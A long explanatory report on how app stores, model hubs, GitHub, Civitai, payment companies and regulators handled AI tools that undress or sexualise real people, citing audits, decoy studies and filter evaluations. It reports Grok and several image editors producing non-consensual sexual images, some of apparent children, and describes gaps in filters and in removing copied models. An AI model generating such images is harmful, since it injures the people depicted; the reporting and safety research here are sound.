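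Rejecting an update is also a mild sanction. The existing version stays in the store, so customers could keep downloading Grok while Apple and xAI negotiated. xAI could also change Grok's filter on its own servers without submitting an update to Apple. Apple's power over xAI came from the threat of removal, which Apple could make when it rejected an update.

Apple's decisions match what outsiders were finding. On 22 January, Conger and colleagues reported that Grok's account on X now largely ignored requests for bikini images, but that the new limits did not cover Grok's app or website, where users could still make sexual content in private. Apple had passed the X app, which had the limits, but not the Grok app. This is some evidence that Apple tested both apps rather than simply accepting the developers' plans.

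Much less is known about Google's response. Google didn't immediately answer Reuters, and iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff* found no public reply from it to the senators. UltraViolet's coalition told Google on 14 January that Grok and X broke five of its policies, including the one on AI-generated content. Judging by its policies, Google had at least as strong a case for acting as Apple did. It may have pressed xAI privately, since Apple's threat was secret for more than two months, but no public record shows that it rejected an update or gave a warning.

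### What xAI changed and who caused it

| When | Change | What testers and reporters found |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 January | X limited Grok's image tool on X to paying users | The number of images fell significantly, but subscribers could still undress people, and the website remained free |
| 14 January | X barred everyone from using Grok's account to put real people in revealing clothing, and blocked such images altogether where they are illegal | Grok mostly refused bikinis on X but allowed some other revealing clothes; the app and website were unaffected |
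| By 30 January | xAI changed the Grok app enough for Apple to approve it | In April the app refused the Tech Transparency Project's test pictures |

The paywall drew immediate criticism. PhoneArena's *The disturbing reason why lawmakers want Apple, Google to remove X* quoted Wyden as saying it made users "pay for the privilege of producing horrific images". Lawfare contrasted it with the obvious alternative of taking the tool offline until it had better safeguards. Futurism noted that subscribers could still use the undressing function. X restricted the function five days later, but Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the separate Grok app still undressed real people.

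Governments were pressing X over Grok's sexualized images from the first week of January. A European Commission spokesman called the images illegal on 5 January, and by 22 January authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had opened investigations. Some countries threatened to suspend X and Grok altogether, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* therefore gives Apple too much credit when it calls the company the instigator of xAI's changes. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* does the same when it says the letter explains them.

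The form of each change gives some idea of who caused it. X blocked certain images only where they are illegal, which looks like a response to governments, because Apple's content rules don't vary with national law in that way. The paywall doesn't fit pressure from Apple or governments very well, since neither Apple's guidelines nor criminal law exempts paying customers. The wider ban of 14 January could have come from Apple, from governments, or from xAI's wish to end the scandal.

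Apple can most plausibly take credit for the change to the Grok app. Eight days after X's ban, the app still lacked the new limits. Apple had rejected it for that kind of failing, and by 30 January had approved a version with further changes. This doesn't prove that Apple caused the change, because governments were also concerned about the app. But US officials had barely intervened by 19 January, according to Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026), while Apple could have cut off new iPhone customers within a day.

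Apple's review of the Grok app did not cover Grok's website or the Grok functions inside X, which is a separate app with its own website. It also did not cover other companies' products, such as the small chat app built on Grok that produced a partly nude picture in April, months after Apple had approved the improved Grok app.

NBC News looked again in April and found dozens of sexualised images of real people that users had posted on X over the previous month. The volume had fallen sharply since January, though the dozens that reporters found can't be compared directly with the millions estimated from samples. iDrop News, summarising NBC's findings, adds that Grok no longer seemed to obey explicit requests for nudity and that none of the recent pictures included obvious photographs of children. It attributes the decline mainly to the novelty wearing off, but it offers no data, and the paywall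 and the ban would have had the same effect.

Those pictures were on X, the app Apple had judged substantially fixed. X responded that its safeguards included "continuous monitoring of public usage", real-time analysis of attempts to evade its filters, and frequent model updates. All of that happens on xAI's servers, where Apple can't check it.

### Large and small developers

The optimistic interpretation is that a store can make a large developer add safeguards without removing its app. Apple refused two inadequate fixes, and xAI, which could afford to build a filter, produced a better one. Ordinary users kept an app they used for other things. Removing the app would have achieved less than it seems, since the website and the copies already on people's phones would still have worked.

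The less flattering interpretation is that Apple negotiated with xAI when it would have removed a small developer's app. In the same month, Apple removed more than two dozen of the undressing apps on the Tech Transparency Project's list. Commenters on the MacRumors story made the same complaint, and iDrop News calls the pattern selective enforcement.

The comparison is less clear-cut than it sounds. The Tech Transparency Project reported that Apple also warned some of the smaller developers on that list and gave them a chance to fix their apps. Some of the removed apps were marketed for undressing people. Grok was not, although a former xAI project lead had boasted online of a "spicy mode that can do nudity". A fair test would compare Grok with small general-purpose image apps that had equally bad filters and count how many got a warning first, but Apple has published nothing that would allow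 this. Popularity hasn't always protected an app, either. Apple had earlier removed Tumblr and Telegram, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes news.

Those precedents also suggest a middle course. The senators had asked for removal only until X dealt with the violations. Apple could have taken Grok off sale in the first week of January and restored it once a version passed review. This would have had little effect on existing users while giving xAI a reason to hurry. Instead, new customers could still download the app at the height of the scandal.

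A lawsuit may have been one reason for caution. In August 2025 Musk accused Apple of keeping rival AI companies from the top of its store rankings, where ChatGPT was then first and Grok sixth (Fortune, 2025). Later that month xAI and X Corp sued Apple and OpenAI for billions of dollars over ChatGPT's integration into the iPhone (Constantin, 2026, *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*). They also accused Apple in the suit of suppressing apps such as Grok (Bonk, 2026, *Elon Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI just moved to dismiss their lawsuit*).

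The case was pending throughout January. If Apple had removed Grok, xAI's lawyers would have had a new example to show the court, whereas Apple could much more easily defend a careful series of warnings and rejections. But no public evidence shows that the suit affected Apple's decision. Google also kept Grok, and xAI had not sued Google in that case, so the lawsuit isn't needed to explain why the app stayed. In September 2026 xAI and X Corp asked the judge to dismiss their claims against Apple, and nobody disclosed any terms.

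The senators made a different comparison, with apps that let people report sightings of US immigration agents. Raskin (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, described their removal in a letter to Google's parent company. In early October 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi publicly called on Apple to remove one of them, ICEBlock, and Apple did so the same day. Within hours Google removed at least four similar apps. All four had passed its review, and most had changed their designs at its request. Their developers had seven days to appeal, and none succeeded.

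Google said it acted because the apps shared the location of a vulnerable group after a recent violent attack. In September 2026, Apple told a lawmaker that it had also acted for safety, according to AppleInsider's *Safety concerns forced ICEblock removal, Apple tells lawmaker* (2026). But in April 2026, a federal judge had issued a preliminary injunction against the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security. The judge found that developers of such apps would probably succeed in showing that the government had unconstitutionally coerced companies into removing lawful speech.

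ICEBlock's developer was an individual and Grok's, xAI, was a large company, but the officials who demanded the removals also had different powers. The head of the Justice Department demanded ICEBlock's removal, while the three senators who demanded Grok's were in the minority party and could ask questions but not prosecute anyone. The contrast is therefore better evidence that Apple and Google respond to powerful officials than that they favour large developers. It also shows that both companies can remove an app within hours, so Apple chose to spend weeks negotiating over Grok.

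## Hugging Face: image editors that run on the site

Apple could test Grok only from the outside, because the image model ran on xAI's computers. Hugging Face can examine many image editors more closely because it runs them itself. The company operates the dominant model hub, which held 1.5 million Spaces and more than 2.9 million models in July 2026, according to *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for AI Forensics (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026). Spaces are web pages where visitors can use a model without installing anything.

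Anyone can publish a model or a Space, and Hugging Face doesn't generally review either beforehand. But outsiders can read the code of a public Space, whereas even Apple can't read the code on an app developer's server.

Hugging Face can do little about files offered for download except withdraw them. But when a model runs in a Space on Hugging Face's computers, the company could in principle refuse a request, as xAI could with Grok.

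### Judging a model that contains no images

*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024), submitted in 2023, gave the first full statement of the problem this creates for a hub. Its first case is about text. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine-learning researcher, trained a language model on more than 130 million posts from a 4chan message board notorious for hate speech. He let it post more than 30,000 messages there, then uploaded it to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it on the site.

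Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case. Three days later its chief executive, Clément Delangue, suggested that the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the features that let people without technical skill use it. Staff eventually blocked all access to the model, and one user objected that "a model is a tool".

Gorwa and Veale think a model is both a tool and a kind of content. It can memorise and reproduce material from its training, so a hub may be distributing copyrighted or illegal content inside the file. But a model that contains nothing objectionable can still be used to make objectionable images. A moderator can judge a photograph by looking at it, but has to run a model file or rely on the developer's description to judge it. People can also adapt a general-purpose model for abuse.

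Gorwa and Veale found that the hubs they studied used licences, limits on who could download a model, automated moderation and openly developed policies. They thought these measures were important but limited, and that many of the safety systems developers built into their models were flawed. The hubs also had little legal guidance, because neither the laws on online platforms nor those on AI clearly covered them.

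The legal gap has since narrowed, notably through a European Union ban that began to apply in December 2026. Hugging Face's *Model Card for NCII-Light-Guard v0.1*, which documents a filter released in 2026, reports that general-purpose editors have recently become much better at making realistic changes to a photograph while keeping the person recognisable. A hub that looks only for models specialised in pornography will therefore miss editors that can undress someone in an ordinary photograph. Delangue's 2022 suggestion, to keep the file but turn off the easy way of using it, would now affect a large part of the site.

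### The content policy and how Hugging Face applies it

The updated content policy that Hugging Face announced in June 2023 forbids sexual content "created without explicit consent" and "any sexual content involving minors". *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, describes further duties for people who upload models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the rules on cyberattacks. The provisions correspond only loosely to the three tests.

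| Provision | Closest test |
|---|---|
| No sexual content made without consent or involving minors | None, since it judges the material itself |
| No models designed to gain unauthorised access to systems or to generate malicious code | Purpose |
| Before uploading, users must reduce the risk that others will use their content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material | Safeguard |
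| Hugging Face may restrict a model case by case, even outside the listed categories | Could support a capability test, but doesn't require one |

The first provision is as hard to apply to image editors as Apple's ban on pornography. Under the third, which is more demanding, a developer who publishes an unfiltered editor that will undress a child in a photograph seems to be in breach before anyone uses it. According to ConductAtlas's summary, this duty doesn't cover images of adults, although the same filter could protect both children and adults.

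In practice, Hugging Face has often acted on particular complaints or on a model's marketing. Stokel-Walker reports that in early October 2026 it removed a model whose name advertised it for cyberattacks but left up others from the same developer that had their safeguards stripped out. The company didn't answer his questions about the difference. It had been inconsistent before. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that models doing essentially the same thing with Joe Biden had stayed up.

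Sexual deepfakes have followed a similar course. In 2025 two news organisations found hundreds of tools on the site for making pornography of famous women. Hugging Face removed some, but many others were still there in June 2026, and most of the uploaders they had identified still seemed to have accounts, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*. If an uploader keeps the account, losing one model costs very little. (Downloadable models of particular people raise the further problem of copies, which *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) investigated on both Hugging Face and Civitai.)

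The reporting procedure also suits software faults better than abuse. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, reporting a repository opens a public discussion about it, whereas reports about comments go to the company's moderators. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself may not know which Space produced it, and if she does, reporting the Space this way means complaining in public.

### What the code and the models allowed

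Bouchaud and Semenzin examined both the Spaces and the models behind them. On 25 June 2026 they collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each. For those that produced images or video, they used a language model to search the code for any check on what users submitted or what the Space returned.

Of the nearly 500 Spaces audited, only 3%, or about 15, checked their output, and none checked the user's written request or uploaded picture. Most of those 15 used a free checker, supplied with the image model Stable Diffusion, that looks for sexually explicit content before the user sees the result. The researchers acknowledge that the language model that read the Spaces' code may have misread some of it. The sample also included Spaces that cannot edit a photograph, so the 3% figure doesn't show how many undressing tools lack checks.

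A Space with no filter might still be safe if its model refused such requests, so the researchers tested the nine models behind the Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant for image editing. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and asked in plain words for a topless version, and seven complied.

Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, calls these the nine most used tools, but the researchers chose them by the site's relevance ranking, which may not match use. Nine is also a small number. If the tools were a random sample of editors, seven failures would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 40% to 97%. The choice still makes sense, because visitors are likely to try the first results. As with the face-swap apps, ordinary use was enough to produce the failures.

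The failures were technically avoidable. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse requests of this kind, according to Stan (2026) in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*.

Bouchaud and Semenzin also found Spaces openly presented as undressing tools, and user posts that compared such services on price and on how well they preserved a person's face. Even a simple purpose test would have caught these.

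### The decoy Spaces

To learn what visitors wanted, Bouchaud and Semenzin published their own image-editing Spaces, which looked like working editors but never made an image. Anyone who submitted a request got a generic error message, and the researchers kept the request. They didn't advertise the Spaces as sexual, and they told visitors not to submit personal information or pictures they had no right to use.

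In one week, the researchers collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. Another AI model classified the submissions, and the researchers checked a subset by hand but published no error rate.

| Finding | Share reported | Approximate number of submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual request | 73% of all | 789 |
| Sought to undress or sexualise the person pictured | 83% of sexual requests, or 61% of all | 655 |
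| Targeted an apparent child | 6.7% of sexual requests, or 4.9% of all | 53 |
| Ordinary editing, such as removing a background | 27% of all | 292 |

The approximate numbers are calculated from the published percentages. In a later note, the researchers put the share of all requests targeting children at up to 4.5%, without explaining the small difference. Women made up 95% of the people users sought to undress or sexualise. Only 3.6% of requests involved recognisable individuals, so a filter that protected only celebrities would have missed nearly all requests.

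The 61% is not quite a measure of attempted non-consensual images. Bouchaud and Semenzin write that they don't know how many of the people pictured were real rather than AI-generated. A few users may also have had consent, although it's hard to believe many did.

The study also does not show how many people sent these requests, because the researchers protected visitors' privacy by recording no accounts or internet addresses. Someone who got an error message might well reword the request and try again, and each version would count separately. The 53 requests about apparent children could therefore have come from 50 people or from five.

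Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73% a lower bound for the sexual share at such Spaces, because theirs weren't branded for sexual use. That is reasonable for Spaces that are, but less convincing for other ordinary-looking editors. The decoys were broken, and people who had been refused elsewhere may have retried more than people who wanted a background removed.

The figure is a poor guide to users of image models in general, because someone whom ChatGPT has refused has a reason to look for an editor without a filter, while someone who wants to brighten a holiday photograph can use almost any editor. Suppose only 2% of all editing requests were attempts to undress somebody. If half of those went to unfiltered Spaces, but only one in 150 of the other requests did, undressing would make up about 60% of the requests those Spaces received. These proportions are invented, but they show how a use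 that is rare elsewhere could become the main use of these Spaces.

Other collections of editing requests have the opposite bias. Hugging Face's model card describes most public datasets of these requests as sources of harmless examples, but some come from public Reddit posts, where people have reason to behave, and others are tests that researchers designed. Grok is a better reason not to assume that abuse stays on obscure sites, although the counts of its images come from a brief craze.

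The bias matters much less for Hugging Face's own decisions, because the company has to manage the visitors it gets. A concentration of people whom other services have refused is a reason to filter more strictly than those services do.

### Whether the site could filter its own editors

Hugging Face reportedly told WIRED that there was a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image editors, that it was working on the problem, and that filtering requests or scanning results across the whole site was not technically possible. Senator Margaret Hassan cited these statements in a letter to Delangue published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026). She asked whether the company had tried either measure, what had prevented it from doing so, and what review a Space received before going public, and requested answers by 20 August. Loupia reports that France's High Commissioner for Children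 referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal material online.

Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) answered the technical objection in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (NCII is non-consensual intimate imagery). They argue that detecting nudity isn't enough, because adults can legitimately make explicit pictures of invented people. Their method checks whether the result is sexual and whether its face matches the one in the photograph the user uploaded. If both are positive, the editor has sexualised a particular person. Free software exists for both checks.

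The method has limits, most of which the researchers describe. Somebody has to choose how similar two faces must be to count as a match. A nudity detector can miss a degrading picture of a person who is still dressed. If the user names a celebrity without uploading a photograph, there is no original face to compare. The software also can't detect consent, so it would flag a picture that somebody made of themselves.

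A host could run these checks on every request as it arrives, or use them to test each Space with a sample photograph. Bouchaud and Faddoul built a system that tests Spaces this second way, and report that in August it found multiple image-editing Spaces that could undress people. Their system is an automated test of safeguards, because a Space with a capable model would still pass if its filter were effective.

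Critics had objected that Spaces run whatever code their developers write, so no single method could moderate them all. Bouchaud and Faddoul found that 83% of the 55 top trending image-editing Spaces used the Gradio framework, which usually lets other software send requests automatically. This is a good answer to the objection as far as testing is concerned, because Hugging Face could test most popular editors before listing them and again whenever a developer changed the code. It can see those changes because it hosts the code.

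It only partly answers what Hugging Face said. Checking every live request would require a filter in each Space or in the framework they share, and a developer could write code that avoids it. Bouchaud and Faddoul also haven't published how many Spaces they tested or how often the system was wrong. But a filter that can't cover the whole site might still cover most of the popular image editors, where the researchers found the problem.

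### A free filter for developers

After the report, what appears to be Hugging Face's machine learning and society team released two versions of a filter that developers can add to their Spaces. The filter uses the written request to estimate the risk that the user is trying to undress or sexualise someone. It is small enough to run without noticeably slowing a demo. The team used a version of Grok to write examples of harmful requests for training the first filter, after several large open-weight models refused to write them.

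Hugging Face's *ncii-guard-v02* reports that, at one setting, the second version of the filter caught 60 of 70 harmful requests in plain English and wrongly flagged 9 of 910 harmless ones. When the team disguised the wording, the filter missed about 30% of the harmful requests. It works only in English, a serious gap on a site where one week's visitors wrote in 33 languages. It also doesn't analyze the photograph, so it can't tell whether the person is a child.

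The team advises developers to use the filter as one signal for human review, not as an automatic block. Whether this advice is right depends heavily on who uses the editor. If 61% of requests were harmful, as at the decoy Spaces, more than 99% of the filter's flags would be correct at the error rates above. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, about 8% would be correct. Automatic blocking could therefore frustrate many innocent users of a mainstream editor, but very few at a Space like the decoys. Seventy harmful examples are too few to make these percentages precise, but the difference between them would remain large even if the error rates were off by a fair amount.

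The filter's page showed 31,271 downloads in a month. That could mean wide adoption, or a few servers fetching the file each time they restart. Developers already had a free image checker in June, when only 3% of the audited Spaces checked their output at all. A free text filter will probably not be used much more widely unless Hugging Face requires some safeguard on the image editors it runs.

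## Civitai and GitHub: removing models that can be copied

A site can remove a model file, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. GitHub, the main site where programmers share code, faced this problem in 2019. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, faced it on a far larger scale in 2025, when it deleted tens of thousands of models of real people.

### DeepNude and GitHub's rule

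DeepNude was a program that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a nude with one click. The technology site Motherboard reported on it on 26 June 2019. Cole (2019) reports in *Creator of DeepNude, App That Undresses Photos of Women, Takes It Offline* that the program's anonymous maker withdrew it the next day, citing overloaded servers and the harm it could do.

Other people soon posted versions of DeepNude on GitHub, which disabled several of them. A GitHub spokesperson quoted on Slashdot said the company did not "proactively monitor" what users posted but did investigate reports of abuse. In mid-July, Poynter (2019) found the code still available on an unnamed popular code-hosting site, and the Daily Dot (2019) reported that copies were spreading elsewhere. The maker had stopped distributing DeepNude within a day of the first article, but this did little to stop copies from spreading.

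GitHub justified the removals partly by its ban on sexually obscene content, an awkward rule to apply to code that contains no pictures. In April 2024 it proposed a rule for deepfake tools. *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) also explains why GitHub was reluctant to remove code. It argues that sharing code always has "some educational value" and that removing it takes away information people need to address serious problems.

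During the public discussion, one developer threatened to stop publishing his software and to give it only to "VIP customers". GitHub replied that it hoped he would keep the project public with a few changes, and that it would now expect projects not to link to sites that promote non-consensual intimate images. Apparently, he could have complied without changing what the software did.

GitHub's current rule bars projects that "encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" the use of AI tools to make non-consensual intimate images, child sexual abuse material or violent extremist propaganda. GitHub says it may consider how a project is configured and marketed, its documentation, the sites it links to, and the help its maintainers give users. This is a purpose test, but it draws on much more evidence than a store listing provides. Months of answers to users' questions are harder to disguise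 than a description, which a developer can reword in a minute.

The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group, reports that GitHub removed several projects under the new rule. According to its *VICTORY! Microsoft’s GitHub Takes Concrete Steps to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, one was a face-swap program used to make 95% of deepfakes. The group credits its own campaign, mainly because GitHub began considering the rule a week after the campaign started.

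GitHub's rule has little effect on the supply of models, because most of the files are hosted elsewhere. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight hubs for image models advertised for uses that hubs prohibit or restrict, then looked for GitHub projects that used them. Of the 1,102 projects they found, only six contained the model files, and only 15 were designed for harmful services. Most of the rest were general software that can load almost any model, and GitHub's rule allows such software.

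### Nearly 35,000 models of real people

Civitai opened in November 2022 and had about 3 million registered users two years later. Many of them publish fine-tunes, which are further-trained versions of a model, often distributed as a small add-on file. A fine-tune may enable the model to reproduce a drawing style or one person's face. Someone who loads a fine-tune of an actress alongside a general-purpose image model can generate any number of pictures of her.

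For *Deepfakes on Demand*, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute collected the records of every Civitai model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". They found 34,439 models, with 14.9 million downloads in total, or about 430 each on average. To see whom such models depict, they also hand-labelled 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two popular families of open-weight models, on Civitai and Hugging Face, using names and descriptions. About 2,080 of these versions depicted identifiable people, of whom 96% were women. Fewer than 200 of those 2,080 were on Hugging Face.

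The researchers made no pictures with the models, so they couldn't measure how many people used them for pornography. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" but well under 1% "nude" or "nsfw". These tags are poor evidence of how people used the models, because uploaders had good reason to avoid sexual tags. Civitai already prohibited sexual or suggestive pictures of real people on its site but didn't clearly prohibit models that could make them. An uploader who chose modest example pictures was therefore within the rules, much like the face-swap developers whose listings never mentioned nudity.

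Not all the people depicted were famous. One woman with a "Celebrity" model had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. Some uploaders said they had needed only 20 pictures of a person, and according to one online tutorial, a fine-tune could be finished in 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. The researchers didn't test these hobbyists' claims, but users uploaded almost 2,400 celebrity models in December 2024 alone, so the work can't have been very hard. Even if nobody has kept a copy of a fine-tune that a hub deletes, someone could make another.

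Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, reached a similar total using Civitai's own label for models of real people. They found the label on about 15% of the site's 221,304 add-on files, or roughly 33,000. Civitai evidently knew which files these were, so it could later delete them easily.

Customers could also pay for pictures or models that nobody had published. Civitai let them post "bounties", which were requests with a reward in Buzz, a site currency that cost a dollar per thousand. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025 and confirmed that 323 asked for deepfakes of real people, disproportionately female celebrities. In 24 of these, the customer had attached example pictures that Civitai rated as adult material. The site's rules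 prohibited combining real people with adult material, and its own systems held both the request and the rating.

### How payment companies forced a ban

Civitai sold Buzz and memberships by credit card, so it relied on payment processors. On 23 April 2025 it tightened its rules under pressure from them. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai banned several kinds of extreme content, stopped people earning money from content that showed real people, and made that content harder to find.

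Despite these concessions, Civitai lost its card processor the following month and announced that it would stop taking card payments on 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. On 22 May it announced that it would remove every model and image depicting a real person, however innocent the depiction.

In that announcement, *Policy Update* (2025), Civitai calls the ban "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and says it had to finish the work that week. The condition and the deadline therefore came from the companies it hoped would replace its processor. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai also cited new AI regulations in the United States and Europe. The Take It Down Act had become law three days before the announcement, so legislation may well have influenced the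 payment companies too.

Payment companies thus achieved in about a month what repeated press reports had not. They had leverage because Civitai was a business with bills to pay, and they have much less over the maker of a free archive. Even Civitai had a partial alternative in cryptocurrency. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites its turn to cryptocurrency as an example of how sites adapt when card processors withdraw.

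The ban was broad enough to cover ordinary portraits and political satire. At least two of the deleted models depicted Vladimir Putin, whom people might reasonably want to satirize. A payment company that wants no connection with deepfake pornography gains nothing by distinguishing models of politicians from models of actresses. In July 2025, a second model-sharing site "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models under similar pressure, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

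### Where the deleted files went

Civitai let uploaders keep access to their models for a short time before it deleted them, and some users spent that time saving other people's models as well. They had begun organising earlier in May, when Civitai said payment companies were forcing it to change its rules.

In July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 of the models Civitai had deleted were on Hugging Face. Wagner and Cetinic had given the reporter a list of at least 50,000 deleted models. That number is plausible, because at December's rate of uploads the 34,439 celebrity models would have grown to about 46,000 by the end of May. The list included each file's hash, a string calculated from the file's contents that identifies it. The reporter traced the models to Hugging Face by looking up entries in an archive that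 Civitai users had built.

That is about a tenth of the deleted models, and it's a minimum because the reporter could find only copies that the archive listed. Nobody can count the copies on private computers, but there were probably a great many, since the models had been downloaded an average of about 430 times each before the ban.

The ban did make the models harder to find. The copies on Hugging Face had names such as "Test model", so a search for an actress's name wouldn't turn them up, and a customer had to know about the separate archive to find them. This probably stopped some casual users, though nobody has measured how many. The generic names also made the copies almost invisible to moderators who relied on names and descriptions.

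Hugging Face could have checked its files against hashes of the models Civitai had deleted, since an exact copy has the same hash whatever its uploader calls it. Wang and colleagues recommend that hubs share hashes. The check would miss altered files, but it would have found the copies that the reporter found. Hugging Face didn't answer 404 Media's questions, and it isn't clear that it thought the models broke its rules. 404 Media found nothing in its content policy that explicitly forbade them, but the Oxford researchers had quoted a clause against content published without the consent of the people represented, and thought every such model probably violated it.

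Wang and colleagues measured the copying again in 2026. One archive, which publishes no content policy, listed 8,318 of the models in their study. Civitai had removed 997 of them (12%), but the archive still made all 997 available. The largest burst of copying came on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai's first rule change and four weeks before it banned models of real people. Somebody was making copies in case Civitai deleted the originals. The researchers call this a migration, but the number of new models of this kind on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

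The archive mostly points to files stored elsewhere. For about a quarter of the models, it linked to copies on Hugging Face, where Wang and colleagues counted 3,820 files uploaded by only 424 accounts. Four-fifths of the repositories holding these files had a blank description or none. A company of Hugging Face's size could feasibly review 424 accounts. The uploaders could open new accounts, but each time they would have to upload the files again and somebody would have to repair the archive's links.

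### What people on 4chan used

Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, studied the people who use such models. They collected 80,366 posts, dated 27 January to 8 March 2026, from a board on the anonymous message site 4chan where users ask others to make sexual images. They used automated classifiers to identify 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos of real people.

They then ran a commercial detector to estimate which model had made each item. It attributed about 42% of the images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15% to Flux. It attributed two-thirds of the videos to Wan, an open-weight model. The image figures leave out pictures in which someone had altered only the clothing, because the detector often misclassifies those as real photographs. It will sometimes misattribute the others too, but the lead of open-weight models is too large for those errors to matter much.

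Users had also posted links to 1,451 fine-tunes that their publishers described as sexually explicit, and 98.7% of the links led to a single archive of models removed from other sites. Nearly all of these fine-tunes originally came from Hugging Face or Civitai. Of the models shared through the archive, 63% had disappeared from the original site at least once but could still be downloaded. Cui and colleagues conclude that harmful models are hard to remove from the internet after release, and that hubs should focus on preventing their publication.

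Their 63% is much higher than the 12% that Wang and colleagues found, probably because the samples differ. Wang's group counted all the models on an archive that broke any hub's policy, including many of cartoon characters that Civitai still allows. The 4chan links were mostly to fine-tunes of particular people, which Civitai had banned. People have more reason to share an archive link when the original is gone.

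Of the fine-tunes of particular people that 4chan users shared, 98.6% depicted female celebrities. But about 56% of the images and videos, and three-quarters of the requests, involved people who weren't celebrities. The classifier that separated the two groups was right 88% of the time in a test, so these figures are approximate. A user no longer needs to fine-tune a model on 20 photographs to make a picture of a classmate or colleague, because a general model adapted for nudity, or a video model, can work from one. Even if Civitai's ban on models of real people had worked perfectly, it would have done little for most of the people targeted on this board.

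The technical work still seems to put people off. Many of those who made the 16,876 requests evidently couldn't, or didn't want to, run a free model themselves. Cui and colleagues could match a reply to only 23% of the requests, though they think the true rate is higher because their software sometimes failed to match faces and some replies may have been private. Just 61 named users had posted a fifth of all the material, and 17 of them also gave others technical advice.

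Closing a site where people share deepfakes has also had disappointing effects. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest deepfake pornography sites, shut down in early May 2025 after losing a service provider, within a week of the House of Representatives passing the Take It Down Act. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro used posts about other kinds of pornography on three other forums to estimate how much deepfake activity those forums would have had without these events. Actual deepfake activity rose above the estimate on all three. On one forum the rise began before either event, so the closure can't explain all of it. The study ran until September 2025, so it also covers the months after Civitai's ban, and deepfake activity on these forums did not visibly fall then.

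### How this differs from removing an app

Removing an app from a store also doesn't end all access to it, since apps that Apple and Google took down still worked on phones that already had them. But most of those apps depend on a company staying in business.

| After removal | App that uses a remote server | Downloaded model file |
|---|---|---|
| Existing copies | Work until somebody shuts down the server | Work on any suitable computer |
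| New users | Can't install it from the store | Can download any copy that somebody has put online |
| Updates | Stop coming through the store | Hardly needed |
| Payments | The store can stop handling them | None needed to run the file |

Old model files fall out of use slowly, even as better ones appear. The fine-tunes that 4chan users shared in early 2026 were most often based on SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion released in 2023.

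Removing a model from a hub has the most effect when the hub also runs the model. Civitai's customers could spend Buzz to make pictures on the site without a powerful computer of their own, and deleting a model ended that service for everyone who depended on it. Other companies may then offer the same model. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of the models in their study available through two commercial APIs, 1,517 of them taken from the archive, though they don't report how many of those Civitai had deleted. But a company that sells access to a copied model can lose its card processor, as Civitai did.

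## Laws that make stores and model providers answerable

Payment companies had power over Civitai because it needed a card processor to stay in business. Legislators have since given public authorities some power over companies that make, sell or host undressing tools. On 16 July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, tried to use that power against app stores by sending cease-and-desist letters to Apple and Google, covering eight apps in Apple's store and five in Google's.

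### The San Francisco letters

Developers had advertised the 13 apps mainly for swapping faces, according to TechSpot, but the city's investigators found that the apps could put someone's face on an explicit picture or generate a fake nude. Chiu accused Apple and Google of "aiding and abetting" the sale of illegal deepfakes by hosting the apps, processing their in-app payments and keeping a share of the money.

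InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on TechCrunch's coverage, describes the letters in more detail. Chiu wrote that both companies had been on notice for almost a year, and he cited the Tech Transparency Project's January and April reports. He warned of civil penalties and asked the companies to contact the city within 28 days. Apple told the press it had removed three of the apps and was closing their developers' accounts. Less is known about Google's response.

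A city attorney can only demand a removal and then sue if the company refuses, although the headline of 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps* makes the letter sound like a court order. No lawsuit against Apple or Google seems to have followed by early December.

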